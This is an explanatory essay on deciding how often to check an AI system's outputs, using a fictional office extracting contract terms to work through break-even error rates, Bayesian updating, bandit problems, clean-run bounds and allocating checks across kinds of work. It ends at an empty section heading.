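# Checking AI outputs to learn how reliable a system is, and when to check less

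## What a check is worth

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems draft letters, write code and extract figures from documents, and some of their output is wrong. Anyone who uses such a system has to decide how much of its output to check. Checking takes time, but it catches mistakes that would otherwise get through. It also gives the user evidence of how often the system errs, which helps them decide whether to check the next hundred outputs. A user who stops checking saves time but no longer gets that evidence.

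Factory inspectors faced much of this problem decades ago when they checked incoming parts. The mathematics of learning by trial, which grew out of thinking about medical experiments, addresses most of the rest of it.

### An office with a thousand contracts

A fictional office uses an AI system to extract the terms of its supplier contracts (renewal dates, notice periods, price caps) into a database. About 1,000 contracts remain. Comparing the extracted terms with the contract and correcting any errors takes 5 minutes per contract. A wrong term that gets into the database causes 100 minutes of work later, when the office misses a renewal date or has to sort out an invoice. Before starting, the office guesses that the system gets about one contract in ten wrong. All other figures about the office are calculated from these numbers.

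For each contract, the office can accept the system's output unchecked, check it, or extract the terms by hand. Biswas (2026), in *Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System*, gave a population of simulated users the same three choices. Someone who checks only has to find the terms and compare them, so checking is better than working by hand on every contract, as long as it is quicker and just as accurate. *The Checking Problem* (2026), which concerns AI in regulated firms, makes a similar distinction. Where checking takes much less work than producing, as in field extraction, a tool is worth using even if staff review everything. It is not worth using in judgement-heavy work, where checking an answer takes nearly as long as reaching one. The office's choice is therefore between accepting and checking.

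### The break-even error rate

A check costs c, an accepted error costs L, and q is the error rate, the share of outputs that are wrong. Accepting an output without checking it costs qL on average, so checking is cheaper whenever qL is greater than c, or equivalently whenever q is greater than c/L. For the office, c/L is 5/100, so the break-even error rate is 5%.

If the system really gets 10% of contracts wrong, accepting its output unchecked loses the office an average of 10 minutes per contract, while checking takes 5. Over 1,000 contracts, that is 167 hours compared with 83. At an error rate of 2%, checking takes more time than it saves, because the office would spend 5 minutes per contract to avoid an average loss of 2.

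The quality-control statistician W. Edwards Deming gave this rule for factory parts in 1986, and Michel Baudin's blog post *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017) calls the ratio Deming's tipping point. The rule is also known as the cost-loss model. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) applies it to answers that someone can review before release. If an answer has a 30% chance of a fault, review is worthwhile when it costs 20% of the loss it would prevent, but not when it costs 40%. When the error rate is known, the best policy is to check either every contract or none, because the calculation is the same for each one. Checking half would only mix the better policy with the worse one.

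A reviewer that can calculate when checking is worthwhile tends to check accordingly. In *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, an AI model reviewed financial briefs drafted by another AI model. The instructions counted a full check as 27 minutes and a missed error as 600, so checking was worthwhile only if the error rate was above 4.5%. The reviewer checked nothing in three out of four reviews when told that the drafter erred 2% of the time, and checked every line when told the rate was 10% or more. This was one model following figures in its instructions, so the result is weak evidence of how people behave.

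The weak point of the rule is L. Baudin objects to Deming's formula because damage to reputation dominates the cost of letting a defect through and is hard to quantify. The office's 100 minutes must be an average over typos that never matter and missed deadlines that matter a great deal. If the true average were 50 minutes, the break-even rate would be 10%, exactly the office's opening guess.

The rule also rests on three simplifications.

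It treats errors as independent, so once the office knows the error rate, a mistake in one contract gives no more information about the next. But real errors cluster. For example, a system that misreads one supplier's template will probably misread every contract that uses it.

The simple break-even calculation assumes that a check finds every error. In Lijo's model, the chance of finding a defect rises with the time spent looking, quickly at first and then more slowly. There is still an error rate below which checking isn't worth the time. It is about 0.85% if a defect takes an average of 5 minutes to find and 10 minutes to repair, and a missed defect wastes 600 minutes.

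The calculation also includes repair in the 5 minutes for every contract, though only wrong outputs need repairing. If reading takes 4 minutes and a repair takes 10, the average at a 10% error rate is still 5 minutes a contract. But catching an error now saves 90 minutes rather than 100, so the break-even error rate falls from 5% to 4/90, or 4.4%. The difference is small here, but it would be large if a repair took nearly as much time as an uncaught error.

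### What the office believes about the error rate

The office needs q to use the rule, but does not know it. It starts with a guess and, over time, builds a record of how many contracts it has checked and how many errors it has found. Bayesian updating is the standard way to combine the guess with the record, and for an error rate it only requires addition.

The office writes its guess as Beta(1,9). Beta(a,b) is a probability distribution over numbers between 0 and 1, with mean a/(a+b). It represents the belief of someone who counts a errors and b correct outputs from earlier checks. Beta(1,9) is therefore equivalent to ten imaginary checks with one error, and its mean is 10%.

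The office checks 20 contracts and finds one error. It adds 1 to the first number and 19 to the second, which gives Beta(2,28), with a mean of 2/30, or about 6.7%. The belief before the checks is called the prior, and the belief afterwards the posterior. The posterior mean lies between the opening guess of 10% and the 5% the office saw, and is closer to the 5% because the 20 real checks count twice as much as the ten imaginary ones. *Verification Learning Theory* (2026) proposes the same formula as a description of people: their sense of a system's reliability is a weighted average of the reliability they were told about and the share of its verdicts they have seen to be right. Whether people learn this way is an empirical question, but the office can use the formula either way.

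The share of errors seen so far is a poor estimate of the error rate after only a few checks, because five clean checks would put the rate at zero, which nobody should believe. Baudin's blog makes this point about suppliers with spotless records and uses Laplace's rule of succession, which starts from one imaginary good result and one imaginary bad one. After five clean checks, Laplace's rule puts the error rate at 1/7, about 14%, and the office's prior puts it at 1/15, or 6.7%. With so few checks, the estimate still depends heavily on the prior.

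The width of a belief will matter as much as its mean. Beta(1,9) is wide, with a 37% chance that the true error rate is below the 5% break-even. An office that had made 1,000 real checks and found 100 errors would have a belief something like Beta(100,900). The mean is still 10%, but the chance of a true rate below 5% is less than one in a million.

### Protection and information

A check is worth something for two separate reasons. It catches the error in this contract if there is one, and its result can change what the office does with later contracts.

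The protective value of a check is the estimated error rate times L. At the start, that is 10 minutes, and the check takes 5. For a given L, the value depends only on the current estimate, so it would be the same if this were the last contract in the pile.

The informative value of a check comes from the chance that the office is currently doing the wrong thing. On its opening belief, the office should check everything, which would take 5,000 minutes, but there is a 37% chance that this is a waste. If the office could learn the true error rate before it began, without spending any time, it would check everything if the rate were above 5% and accept everything if it were below. Averaged over the opening belief, knowing the rate would save just under one minute a contract, or about 16 hours over the whole pile. Real checks reveal the error rate slowly, so the information they provide can save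 at most about 16 hours.

With only 20 contracts left, the same knowledge would save 20 minutes in all. The number of remaining tasks to which a lesson applies is called the horizon. A lesson is worth more when the horizon is longer and when there is more uncertainty about the rate. The office whose belief is Beta(100,900) would gain almost nothing from learning the true rate, even with 1,000 contracts to go, because it could hardly change the decision.

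At the opening estimate of 10%, each check saves the office more time than it takes by preventing errors, so learning about the system's reliability requires no extra time. If the estimate later falls to 4%, a check takes 5 minutes and prevents an average loss of 4 minutes, so it is worth doing only if what the office learns is worth the remaining minute. How long to keep checking at that net loss needs a separate calculation.

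Valuing checks one at a time can miss what a run of them is worth. If the first check comes up clean, the estimated error rate falls from 10% to 1/11, about 9%. If it turns up an error, the estimate rises to 2/11, about 18%. Either way the office goes on checking, so the first result, taken alone, changes no decision and has no informative value. Eleven clean checks in a row would bring the estimate down to 4.8%, below the break-even rate, and under the initial belief there is a 45% chance of such a run. An office that checks eleven contracts, then accepts the rest if all eleven were right and otherwise keeps checking everything, saves 106 minutes on average compared with checking everything regardless.

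### A bandit that hides its payoffs

Mathematicians call this a bandit problem, after the "one-armed bandit", or slot machine. A player faces several machines with unknown payoffs and has a limited number of pulls. With each pull, the player earns something and learns a little about the machine. Exploitation means pulling the machine that looks best so far, and exploration means trying a doubtful one in case it is better. William R. Thompson introduced the problem in 1933 with medical trials in mind. A doctor who always gives the treatment that seems better may never find out that the other one works better.

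*Metacognitive Bandits*, by Kumar, Patel and colleagues, treats the use of AI advice as a two-armed bandit problem, with oneself and the AI as the arms. Participants judged which way a cloud of dots was moving and could ask a simulated AI for its opinion. They learned about the AI's ability only when they asked, but asking was enough because the experiment told them after each trial whether their final answer was right.

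The office gets no such feedback. It can use the system's output a thousand times and learn almost nothing about its reliability, because a wrong notice period looks just like a right one in the database. The office does eventually lose the 100 minutes, but months later, perhaps when the whole pile is done, and whoever untangles the invoice may never trace the problem back to the extraction. Biswas builds this into the simulated users, whose belief moves a full step towards the truth when they verify an output, but a smaller step towards an overly optimistic estimate when they accept one.

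*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies this feature in isolation, using a bandit in which the player always receives the payoff but must pay a fee to see it. As with the first contract, a single observation usually doesn't change which arm looks best, so a player who looks only one step ahead stops paying too soon. Hiding the payoffs also increases regret, the reward lost compared with always choosing the best arm. In an ordinary bandit with n rounds, worst-case regret grows like the square root of n. With a fee for looking, it grows like n to the power 2/3. If the job is eight times longer, worst-case regret rises a little under threefold in the ordinary bandit and fourfold in the one with a fee.

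The office gets more from a check than the player does in the bandit of Krueger and colleagues. The fee only lets the player see the result, while the office's 5-minute check also produces a corrected contract.

A gambler learns about an unfamiliar slot machine arm by taking the risk of pulling it. The office learns how risky it is to accept contracts unchecked by checking them, which is the cautious option. As a result, it is more likely to correct an overestimate of the error rate than an underestimate. If it expects 20% errors when the true rate is 2%, it checks, wastes 3 minutes per contract, and learns from the results that its estimate was too high. If it expects 2% when the true rate is 20% and follows only the break-even rule, it accepts everything unchecked. It then loses an extra 15 minutes per contract, or 250 hours over the pile, and sees nothing along the way that would correct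 its estimate.

Lijo's model is similarly lopsided even with learning left out. A reviewer who believes the error rate is ten times lower than it is loses about 34 minutes a task, while one who believes it is ten times higher loses about 7. These figures assume that errors are common enough for both reviewers to do some checking.

### When one error would be catastrophic

So far, the informative value of checks has mattered because we had a real chance of learning that checking was unnecessary. For some work we have no such chance, so whether to check depends only on the protection a check provides.

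Suppose that missing a clause in one of these contracts would lose the office 500,000 minutes, roughly five years of one person's work. The break-even error rate falls to 5/500,000, or 0.001%. If the office checked 999 contracts and every one was right, its estimate of the error rate would be 1/1009, or about 0.1%. That is still a hundred times the break-even rate, so it should check the last contract too. With the same opening belief, even a perfect record on the first 999 contracts would not justify accepting the last one unchecked if an error would lose the office more than about 5,000 minutes, or 84 hours. Outside evidence could raise that threshold by justifying a much lower starting estimate, but the office would need a lot of it.

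A stricter standard is 95% confidence that the error rate is below the break-even rate. Lijo calculates that meeting it takes about 3 divided by the break-even rate in checked outputs, with no errors in any of them. That is 352 drafts at a break-even rate of 0.85%, which a busy office could manage, and 300,000 at 0.001%.

In 2024 the American Bar Association's Formal Opinion 512 advised that a lawyer who uses AI to summarise many long contracts may not need to review them all by hand, if the lawyer has first tested the tool on a smaller subset and found the summaries accurate. National Law Review's *The American Bar Association and Mississippi Bar Are Giving Lawyers Flawed AI Guidance* (2026) objects that the example leaves out the importance of the contracts, the consequences of a missed provision and whether the subset was representative. It also raises the separate problem of whether the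 tool has changed since the test. In terms of the break-even rule, the opinion covers the tool's record but not L. A good subset test might be enough for supplier contracts with 100 minutes at stake, but no subset of practical size would be enough for a contract on which an acquisition depends.

The commentary goes further and rejects reduced checking for most legal tasks, especially legal research, regardless of the lawyer's past experience with the tool. The rule mostly leads to the same conclusion for citations, because confirming that a case exists takes minutes and filing an invented one can bring court sanctions.

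The assumption that a check finds every error is also less safe when the stakes are very high. If the office's check misses one error in twenty, then at a 10% error rate and with 500,000 minutes at stake, a checked contract still carries an expected loss of 2,500 minutes. That is far less than the 50,000 minutes expected from accepting it unchecked, but still far too much. *When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (2026) derives a general result for AI agents that must decide whether to act on stored information. With an imperfect check, the demand for checking can rise as the stakes grow and then collapse, because past some point it is better to abstain, meaning not to use the output at all. For the office, abstaining means having one person, or two people separately, read the contract from scratch, the option it dropped at the start.

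## Forming a first estimate and dividing the work into kinds

The office could have based its opening guess of one wrong contract in ten on published tests, a colleague's experience with the system, or the developer's claims. Each of these estimates would come from other people's contracts and would often use a different definition of an error.

### Where a first estimate comes from

Published error rates for contract extraction vary widely. *A Few Good Clauses* (Lincoln, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) tested six AI models on 24 public contracts that lawyers had annotated, and between 19% and 31% of what the models extracted failed to match the annotations. *LegalHalluLens* (Yadav and Gurugubelli, 2026) tested four models on 510 contracts and counted 62% to 66% of the extracted clauses as wrong. The two papers used different models and also marked the results differently. *LegalHalluLens*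 used another AI model as the marker, which failed any extraction that lost an exception or changed the force of an obligation. *A Few Good Clauses* passed a date if the model had pointed to a passage overlapping the right one, so a wrong date read from the right clause could count as correct.

Published results differ even more on notice periods, which the office cares about. In *ContractEval* (2025), two small models, GPT 4.1 mini and Gemma 3 12B, scored close to zero on clauses about the notice needed to stop a renewal. The model that Lincoln and colleagues trained for contracts got a perfect score on renewal notice periods. Better models probably explain part of that gap, but the office can't tell how much.

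Published error rates are also usually per term, while the office needs a rate per contract. If the system gets each of three terms wrong 5% of the time, and the errors are independent, about 14% of contracts will contain at least one error. An office that used 5% as its first estimate would start at its break-even rate, when it should start well above it.

A developer's figures should be discounted further, because the developer chose the test. Lincoln and colleagues work for Onit, whose model narrowly came top in their comparison, which reported no confidence intervals. They drew contracts only from a pool of documents that were at least 10,000 tokens long (tokens are the words and word fragments that a model processes) and in which a preliminary pass had found at least 22 of the 26 terms they were testing for. This would have excluded a two-page supplier agreement, for example. The paper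 states all of this openly and nothing here suggests bad faith, but the result describes long, fairly complete contracts.

A colleague's record with the system may be the evidence closest to the office's own work, if the colleague checked the outputs. "We've used it for a year and never had a problem" mostly describes outputs that nobody examined. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to judging the safety of medical treatments, recommends asking two things about any report of no side effects: how thoroughly the researchers looked, and how many patients they studied and for how long. The same questions apply to a colleague who reports no problems.

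### How much the first estimate should count

Two people can both expect a 10% error rate and react very differently to the same evidence. The weighted average in Christoph Trattner's October 2026 preprint, *Verification Learning Theory*, has a parameter for this, written κ (kappa). The updated estimate of reliability is

(κ × stated reliability + verdicts seen to be right) / (κ + verdicts seen)

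so the stated reliability counts as much as κ observed verdicts. With a stated reliability of 90%, κ = 10 gives the office's Beta(1,9) and κ = 100 gives Beta(10,90). The preprint is a theory with simulations, in which κ ran from 2 to 30. Trattner collected no data, so the formula shows what a choice of κ implies but gives no evidence about which choice is right.

Suppose the office checks 20 contracts and finds no errors. The weak prior, Beta(1,9), becomes Beta(1,29), with a mean of 3.3% and a 77% chance that the true rate is below the 5% break-even. The strong prior, Beta(10,90), becomes Beta(10,110), with a mean of 8.3% and a 7.5% chance that the rate is below 5%. Checking the next contract is still worth doing under the strong prior but not under the weak one. Starting from the strong prior, the office would need 101 clean checks in a row to bring its mean estimate below 5%, compared with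 11 from the weak one.

A strong prior wastes time if the first guess is too high. If the true error rate is 2% and errors turn up at that rate, the estimate falls to 5% after about 17 checks under the weak prior and about 167 under the strong one. At an average of 3 minutes each, the 150 extra checks waste seven and a half hours.

A strong optimistic prior is worse because, as noted earlier, an office that accepts everything sees nothing that would correct the prior. Say the developer claims 98% reliability. If the office counts the claim as ten checks, one error in the first 13 contracts raises its estimated error rate above 5%. If it counts the claim as 100 checks, raising the estimate above 5% takes four errors in the first 19 contracts, and the office has little reason to check that many.

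The office can choose the weight by asking how many clean checks of its own would make it abandon the guess. If the answer is about a dozen, Beta(1,9) is about right and Beta(10,90) is too heavy. When the evidence comes as counts, the office can shrink both counts. For example, if a colleague found 2 errors in 40 similar contracts, the full counts give Beta(2,38). If the office thinks those contracts only loosely resemble its own, it might count them at a quarter and start from Beta(0.5,9.5), which has the same mean of 5% but shifts much sooner as new checks come in. How loosely the contracts resemble each other remains a judgement. Published benchmarks differ so widely that they probably deserve the weight of only a handful of checks.

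### What a clean record can prove

After enough checks the prior matters little, and the error rate can be bounded without one. If the true error rate is q, the chance of n clean checks in a row is (1 − q)^n, which falls as q rises. The 95% upper bound on q is the rate at which a clean run would happen only 5% of the time. This is very nearly 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

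Sixty clean checks therefore support the claim "under 5%", and 300 support "under 1%". Lijo's figure of 3 divided by the break-even rate comes from this calculation. *Missing data as data* credits this "rule of three" to Hanley and Lippman-Hand, and drug safety researchers use it when a trial turns up no cases of some side effect. The 3 becomes 2.3 for 90% confidence and 4.6 for 99%. If the checks turn up one error, it takes 93 of them, rather than 60, to support "under 5%".

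The bound is an upper limit, but people sometimes mistake it for an estimate. After 20 clean checks it is about 14%, which is higher than the office's initial guess of 10%, even though the office's estimate has fallen to 3.3%. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that in medicine, too, the rule can assign an unobserved side effect a higher frequency than it really has. The perfect score on renewal notice periods leaves room for an error rate of nearly 12%, even if all 24 contracts contained one.

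These estimates assume that each check is a separate piece of evidence. When checks are related, the uncertainty can be much larger. In an example from *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026), an AI agent attempts 20 tasks 20 times each. Treating the 400 attempts as independent gives a standard error of 2.5 percentage points for the average success rate. Treating the 20 tasks as the independent units gives 7.3, because repeating a task gives a better measurement of that task but no information about others. Contracts on the same supplier template behave somewhat like repeated attempts. In the extreme case, where the system handles every contract on a template alike, 60 clean checks spread over ten templates provide only as much evidence as ten independent checks, and the ceiling on the error rate is 26% instead of 5%.

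### Why one record should not cover unlike work

Suppose that 900 of the office's contracts follow a standard form and 100 are unusual because they have negotiated terms, old amendments, or a price cap buried in a schedule. The system gets 1% of the standard ones wrong and 20% of the unusual ones.

| | Contracts | Error rate | Expected loss if accepted (minutes) | Cost if checked (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
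| Standard | 900 | 1% | 900 | 4,500 |
| Unusual | 100 | 20% | 2,000 | 500 |
| All together | 1,000 | 2.9% | 2,900 | 5,000 |

An office that kept one record for all its contracts would see an error rate of about 2.9%, well below break-even, and would accept everything. It would lose 2,900 minutes, more than two-thirds of it on a tenth of the contracts. An office that kept separate records for standard and unusual contracts would accept the standard ones and check the unusual ones, for a total of 1,400 minutes, which is 25 hours less.

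More checks on the whole pile would not reveal this. Sixty contracts drawn at random would include about six unusual ones, and if the system made errors on 20% of unusual contracts, all six would still come up clean about a quarter of the time. The error rate for the whole pile might be under 5%, but six clean checks on unusual contracts support only the claim that their error rate is under 39%.

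The example's numbers are invented, but there is some reason to expect the pattern. Arbel and Hoffman (2026), in *Generative Gap Filling*, hid a negotiated term in real contracts and had language models predict it from the rest of the document. The models were nearly always right when the term was commercially normal, and right about 60% of the time when it was unusual. Predicting a missing term is different from extracting one that is present, but a model that strongly favours the usual answer could plausibly write the usual notice period where the contract has an odd one. To catch such errors, Yadav and Gurugubelli's system includes a step that checks whether a number appears word for word in the contract or has been replaced by a common value.

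Their results suggest dividing the work by term as well as by contract. When the models had located a clause, they got its content wrong 29% to 35% of the time for dates and durations, and 65% to 74% for amounts and obligations. The strict marking inflates all these figures, but the gap appeared in all four models. An office that found a similar gap might stop checking renewal dates well before it stopped checking price caps.

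### How finely to divide

Dividing the work into more kinds leaves fewer checks for each. Sixty clean checks on one kind of contract support an error rate of "under 5%", but the same 60 spread evenly over six kinds support only "under 26%" for each. Reaching 5% for all six would take 360 clean checks, or 30 hours. With twenty kinds of 50 contracts each, the office would run out of contracts before it reached 60 checks on any of them.

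Dividing the work into kinds is useful only if it might change what the office does. Separating contracts with a 1% error rate from contracts with a 3% rate achieves nothing when both are below break-even, but separating 3% from 8% helps when break-even lies between them. It also helps to separate contracts by how much time an error would waste, since a kind with 500 minutes at stake has a break-even rate of 1% and needs a much longer clean record than a kind with 100. The office must also be able to tell the kinds apart before it checks. It can use the supplier's name, the length of the document or the presence of amendments, but not whether the renewal clauses are confusing, because finding that out takes most of a check.

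### Letting related kinds lend each other evidence

Partial pooling is a middle course between keeping one record for everything and keeping a separate record for each kind. It treats the kinds' error rates as draws from one shared Beta(a,b) distribution, and estimates a and b from all the records together. The estimate for each kind is then (a + its errors) / (a + b + its checks). This is the same updating formula as before, except that the prior comes from the records of all the kinds.

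Suppose the office's established kinds of work average 4% errors and have similar error rates, giving a shared distribution of Beta(2,48). A new kind shows 2 errors in its first 10 checks. Its observed error rate is 20%, but the pooled estimate is 4/60, or 6.7%. If the established kinds had also averaged 4% but varied a lot, the shared distribution might be Beta(0.4,9.6), and the estimate for the new kind would be 12%. The more the established kinds differ, the less they affect the estimate for a new one. Their effect also shrinks as the new kind builds up its own record. After 20 errors in 100 checks, the estimates would be 14.7% with the first distribution and 18.5% with the second.

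Tironi, Maia Polo and Mesquita (2026), in *Few Trials, Many Metrics*, tested this kind of shared distribution on AI models attempting mathematics and science questions. Using only five of the 80 recorded attempts at each question, they estimated how a model would do over 60 attempts, including its chance of succeeding every time. Taken at face value, five successes out of five imply 60 out of 60, which is far too optimistic. Fitting one distribution across all the questions cut the average error from 12.9 to 4.8 percentage points on a set of 30 competition problems, and from 13.7 to 1.4 on 3,600 science questions. Once there were as many recorded attempts as attempts in the run being estimated, direct estimates were more accurate, and Tironi and colleagues recommend them there. Because they estimated performance across a whole set of questions, the test supports the shared distribution but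 doesn't directly show better estimates for single kinds of work. *Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) uses a similar model to reduce the noise from a task with only a few questions.

Four or five kinds are too few to show how much kinds vary, so the office would largely be choosing a and b by judgement. Partial pooling also assumes that nothing known in advance marks one kind as harder. If the office pooled its 100 unusual contracts with the standard ones, the results on the standard contracts would make the system look more reliable on the unusual ones than is justified. A kind needs its own prior when there is reason to expect more errors in it.

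*Prediction-Powered Inference Across Many Tasks for AI Evaluation & Social Science Research* (2026) offers a more cautious way to borrow evidence across tasks whose labels are collected and scored in the same way. Its estimates are more precise if the tasks are alike and remain valid if they aren't.

### Dividing a limited budget of checks

The office has several kinds of work and limited hours, so it has to decide which kind to check next. *Allocating Human Oversight in AI-Enabled Analytics* (Ye, Lyu and Tao, 2026) studies a general version of this problem, in which a firm wants to estimate an average for each of many tasks. The firm has a cheap AI prediction for every item and can buy a human label for some. In the office, the label would be the result of a check, and the prediction might be a second AI system's opinion on whether the extraction is right.

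Here, the difficulty of a task is the variance that remains after making the best use of the AI prediction. If the difficulties were known, the best plan would give each task a number of labels proportional to √(wA/c), where A is the difficulty, w the importance of the task and c the cost of a label. A task four times as difficult as another, with the same importance and label cost, would get twice as many labels.

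The difficulties aren't known beforehand, so the algorithm estimates them as it goes. It starts by collecting a few labels for every task (three, in the experiments) and estimating each task's difficulty from them. It adds a margin for uncertainty to each estimate, wider for tasks with fewer labels. It then collects the next label where it expects the largest reduction in error per unit of cost, updates the estimate, and repeats until the budget runs out. Without the margin, which is standard in bandit problems, a task that looked easy by luck in its first three labels might not get another for a long time.

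Ye and colleagues prove that the algorithm's excess expected error, compared with a planner who knew all the difficulties, shrinks at least as fast as (ln B)/B², where B is the budget. The planner's error shrinks as 1/B, so the excess becomes small even relative to that error. The proof covers a version with a theoretically derived margin and holds once the budget is large enough. The experiments used a version with a smaller, tuned margin.

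In simulations with 100 tasks and 2,000 labels, the algorithm's expected error was 3.4% above the ideal, compared with 36.4% for an even split of labels. It matched the accuracy of an even split with 18% to 23% fewer labels. The gain was much smaller on real data, a survey of 68 questions with over 2,000 respondents and AI predictions of their answers, where the algorithm saved at most 4.5% of the labels. The hardest question was about ten times as difficult as the easiest, which under the square-root rule justifies only about three times as many labels, so an even split was already not far from ideal. Below about 1,650 labels, or 24 per question, the even split gave more accurate estimates.

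That last result came mainly from yes-or-no questions, the kind you ask when counting errors. When the early answers to such a question were nearly all the same, its estimated variance dropped, and the algorithm moved on while its estimate was still wrong. A run of error-free checks on one kind of contract lowers the estimated variance in the same way. Ye and colleagues found that a wider margin, or a less extreme estimate of the variance, reduces the problem.

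Ye and colleagues also have a different goal from the office's. They minimise the squared error of the estimates, which stands in for the harm from bad decisions when that harm varies smoothly, but the office's decision changes at a single threshold. With no second AI system to help, the difficulty of estimating an error rate q is q(1 − q), so if both kinds matter equally, their rule gives unusual contracts four times as many checks as standard ones, or 80 out of 100. Long before the eightieth, the office would know that an error rate near 20% is above 5%, while 20 clean checks on standard contracts would leave the ceiling on their error rate at 14%. For learning, the office should check the kinds whose error rates might lie on either side of its threshold, though checks on unusual contracts are still worth making for the errors they catch.

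### What to write down

If the office records only the number of checks and errors, it can't divide them by kind later. If it decides in its third week that amended contracts are a separate kind, it can separate the earlier results only if it noted which contracts had amendments. Each check therefore needs an entry with the kind of contract, the supplier (since errors cluster by template), the date, and the version of the system, as far as the developer discloses it. Recording the date and version lets the office set aside old results if the system changes.

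The entry should also state what counted as an error. If one reviewer marks "60 days" as wrong because the contract says "60 business days" and another lets it pass, the recorded rate will depend on who is reviewing. A written definition prevents some of this, and a brief note on what went wrong lets the office recount later under a different definition. Yadav and Gurugubelli's labels, which distinguish a missing condition from an invented one, are a useful starting point. They found that two systems with the same overall error rate of about 52% could differ in which of these errors they tended to make. A missed "unless renewed in writing" and an invented one may have very different consequences for an office that relies on notice periods.

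Severity belongs in the entry for the same reason. The office guessed that each accepted error wastes 100 minutes, and it can improve that guess by estimating how much time each error it catches would have wasted. Twenty such estimates might show that most errors are harmless typos, which would raise the break-even rate, or that wrong price caps waste five times as much time as wrong dates, which would justify separate records for the two.

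An office also needs to log the checks that find no errors. These entries are easy to skip because they are tedious, but an office that records only errors won't know whether the six it found came from 60 checks or 600.

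## Deciding when to stop checking everything

Suppose all 1,000 contracts are of one kind, so one record covers them. The office begins by checking every contract because its initial estimate of 10% is above the 5% break-even rate. It updates the estimate as the record grows, and at some point it has to decide whether it can accept the remaining contracts without checking them.

### Looking only at the next contract

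The simplest rule compares the latest estimate with the break-even rate. Bandit researchers call this a greedy or myopic rule because it accounts only for the present task.

An office that starts from a Beta(1,9) prior and finds k errors in n checks estimates the error rate at (1 + k)/(10 + n). This estimate equals 5% when n = 10 + 20k. If the office finds no errors, the estimate is exactly 5% after ten checks, where checking and accepting are equally good, and falls below 5% after the eleventh. Each error adds 20 checks, since 5% is one error in 20. An error in the fourth contract moves the stopping point from 10 checks to 30, and a second error in the eighteenth contract moves it to 50.

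With a true error rate of 2%, the office stops after about 17 checks on average, and with a rate of 4%, after about 50. Either way, it wastes about 50 minutes, because a rate closer to break-even takes more checks to establish but each unnecessary check wastes less time (1 minute at 4%, 3 minutes at 2%). Above break-even, the number of checks required tends to grow faster than the office can complete them. At 10%, twenty checks find two errors on average, which add 40 checks to the requirement. The office may still stop early by luck if its first checks find no errors.

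The greedy rule doesn't depend on the number of contracts left. An office with 20 contracts to go stops at the same point as one with 20,000, which is far too soon for a long pile. After ten clean checks the office's belief is Beta(1,19), which leaves a 38% chance that the true error rate is above 5%. Learning the true rate at that moment would save the office an average of 1.8 minutes on each of the remaining 990 contracts, or about 30 hours. The same knowledge was worth about 16 hours at the start, so under the greedy rule the office stops checking when it has more to gain from learning than it had at the start.

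### Why one more check looks worthless

The obvious fix is to also count the value of the information each check provides. The office would keep checking as long as the errors prevented, plus the improvement in its later decisions, are worth more than the 5 minutes a check takes. But that improvement is hard to measure one check at a time.

After 30 clean checks, an office's belief about the error rate is Beta(1,39), with a mean of 2.5%, so the next check takes 5 minutes and prevents an average loss of 2.5 minutes. If that check finds an error, the belief becomes Beta(2,39), with a mean of 2/41, or 4.9%. This is still below break-even, so the office would accept the next contract whatever the check showed. Like the very first check, this one has no informative value on its own, so an office that values each check on its own would stop checking.

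The same reasoning applies to every later check, as long as the office considers them one at a time. But two errors in the next two contracts would raise the estimate to 7.1%, and the office would go back to checking every contract.

The contrast between one check and several is an old puzzle in economics. Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, traces it to Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz, who pointed out in 1984 that information need not show diminishing returns. Whitmeyer adds that this depends on how one measures information, and that under one natural measure the returns do diminish. An office measures information in checks, and when each check has a right-or-wrong result, it is hard to avoid returns that rise before they diminish. *Optimal Learning for Sequential Decisions in Laboratory Experimentation* (2020), a guide for scientists running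 expensive experiments, compares a single success-or-failure result to judging a baseball hitter on one turn at bat. The value of such experiments follows an S-curve, almost flat at first, then steep, then flat again.

### Valuing a batch

The solution is to value several checks together. Suppose the office, after its 30 clean checks, considers checking 20 more contracts before deciding about the rest. The 20 checks take 100 minutes and save 50 minutes on average by preventing errors, for a net loss of 50 minutes.

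If the batch turns up no errors or one, the office accepts the rest, as it would have done anyway. With two errors the estimate is 3/60, or 5%, and accepting and checking are equally good. With three or more, the estimate is at least 6.7% and the office returns to checking everything. Under its current belief, the chance of that is 3.5%. Returning to checking would save 1.7 minutes on each later contract after three errors, 3.3 after four, and so on. Weighted by their probabilities, these savings average 0.083 minutes for each contract after the batch. The batch saves as much time as it takes if about 600 contracts remain after it. The office has 950, so it expects the 50-minute batch to save 79 minutes.

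Batches of other sizes, valued in the same way from the same belief, give the S-curve:

| Extra checks after 30 clean ones | Net cost (minutes) | Average gain per later contract (minutes) | Later contracts needed to pay for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5 | 0 | never pays |
| 2 | 5 | 0.003 | 1,900 |
| 5 | 12.5 | 0.019 | 650 |
| 11 | 27.5 | 0.059 | 460 |
| 20 | 50 | 0.083 | 600 |
| 40 | 100 | 0.144 | 690 |

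The laboratory guide's remedy is to find the batch size with the highest average gain per check and use that average as the value of the next check. It credits the idea to Frazier and Powell's *Paradoxes in learning and the marginal value of information*. For the office, the best batch size is 11 checks, which gains 0.0054 minutes per check for each later contract. The guide multiplies this gain by the number of tasks remaining and adds the immediate result of the check. With 970 contracts left, the information from one check is worth about 5.2 minutes and the immediate result is a loss of 2.5 minutes, so the office should check. It doesn't have to finish the batch, because it repeats the calculation after every result.

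How many contracts must remain depends heavily on how long the clean run already is. For a batch of 20:

| Clean checks so far | Estimated error rate | Net cost of 20 more (minutes) | Later contracts needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5.0% | 0 | any number |
| 20 | 3.3% | 33 | 94 |
| 30 | 2.5% | 50 | 600 |
| 40 | 2.0% | 60 | 2,300 |
| 50 | 1.7% | 67 | 13,000 |

As the run of clean checks gets longer, each further check prevents less and is less likely to change the office's mind. The second effect is much larger. Between 20 and 50 clean checks, the net cost of a batch doubles, while the gain per later contract falls by a factor of 70.

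### Following up an error

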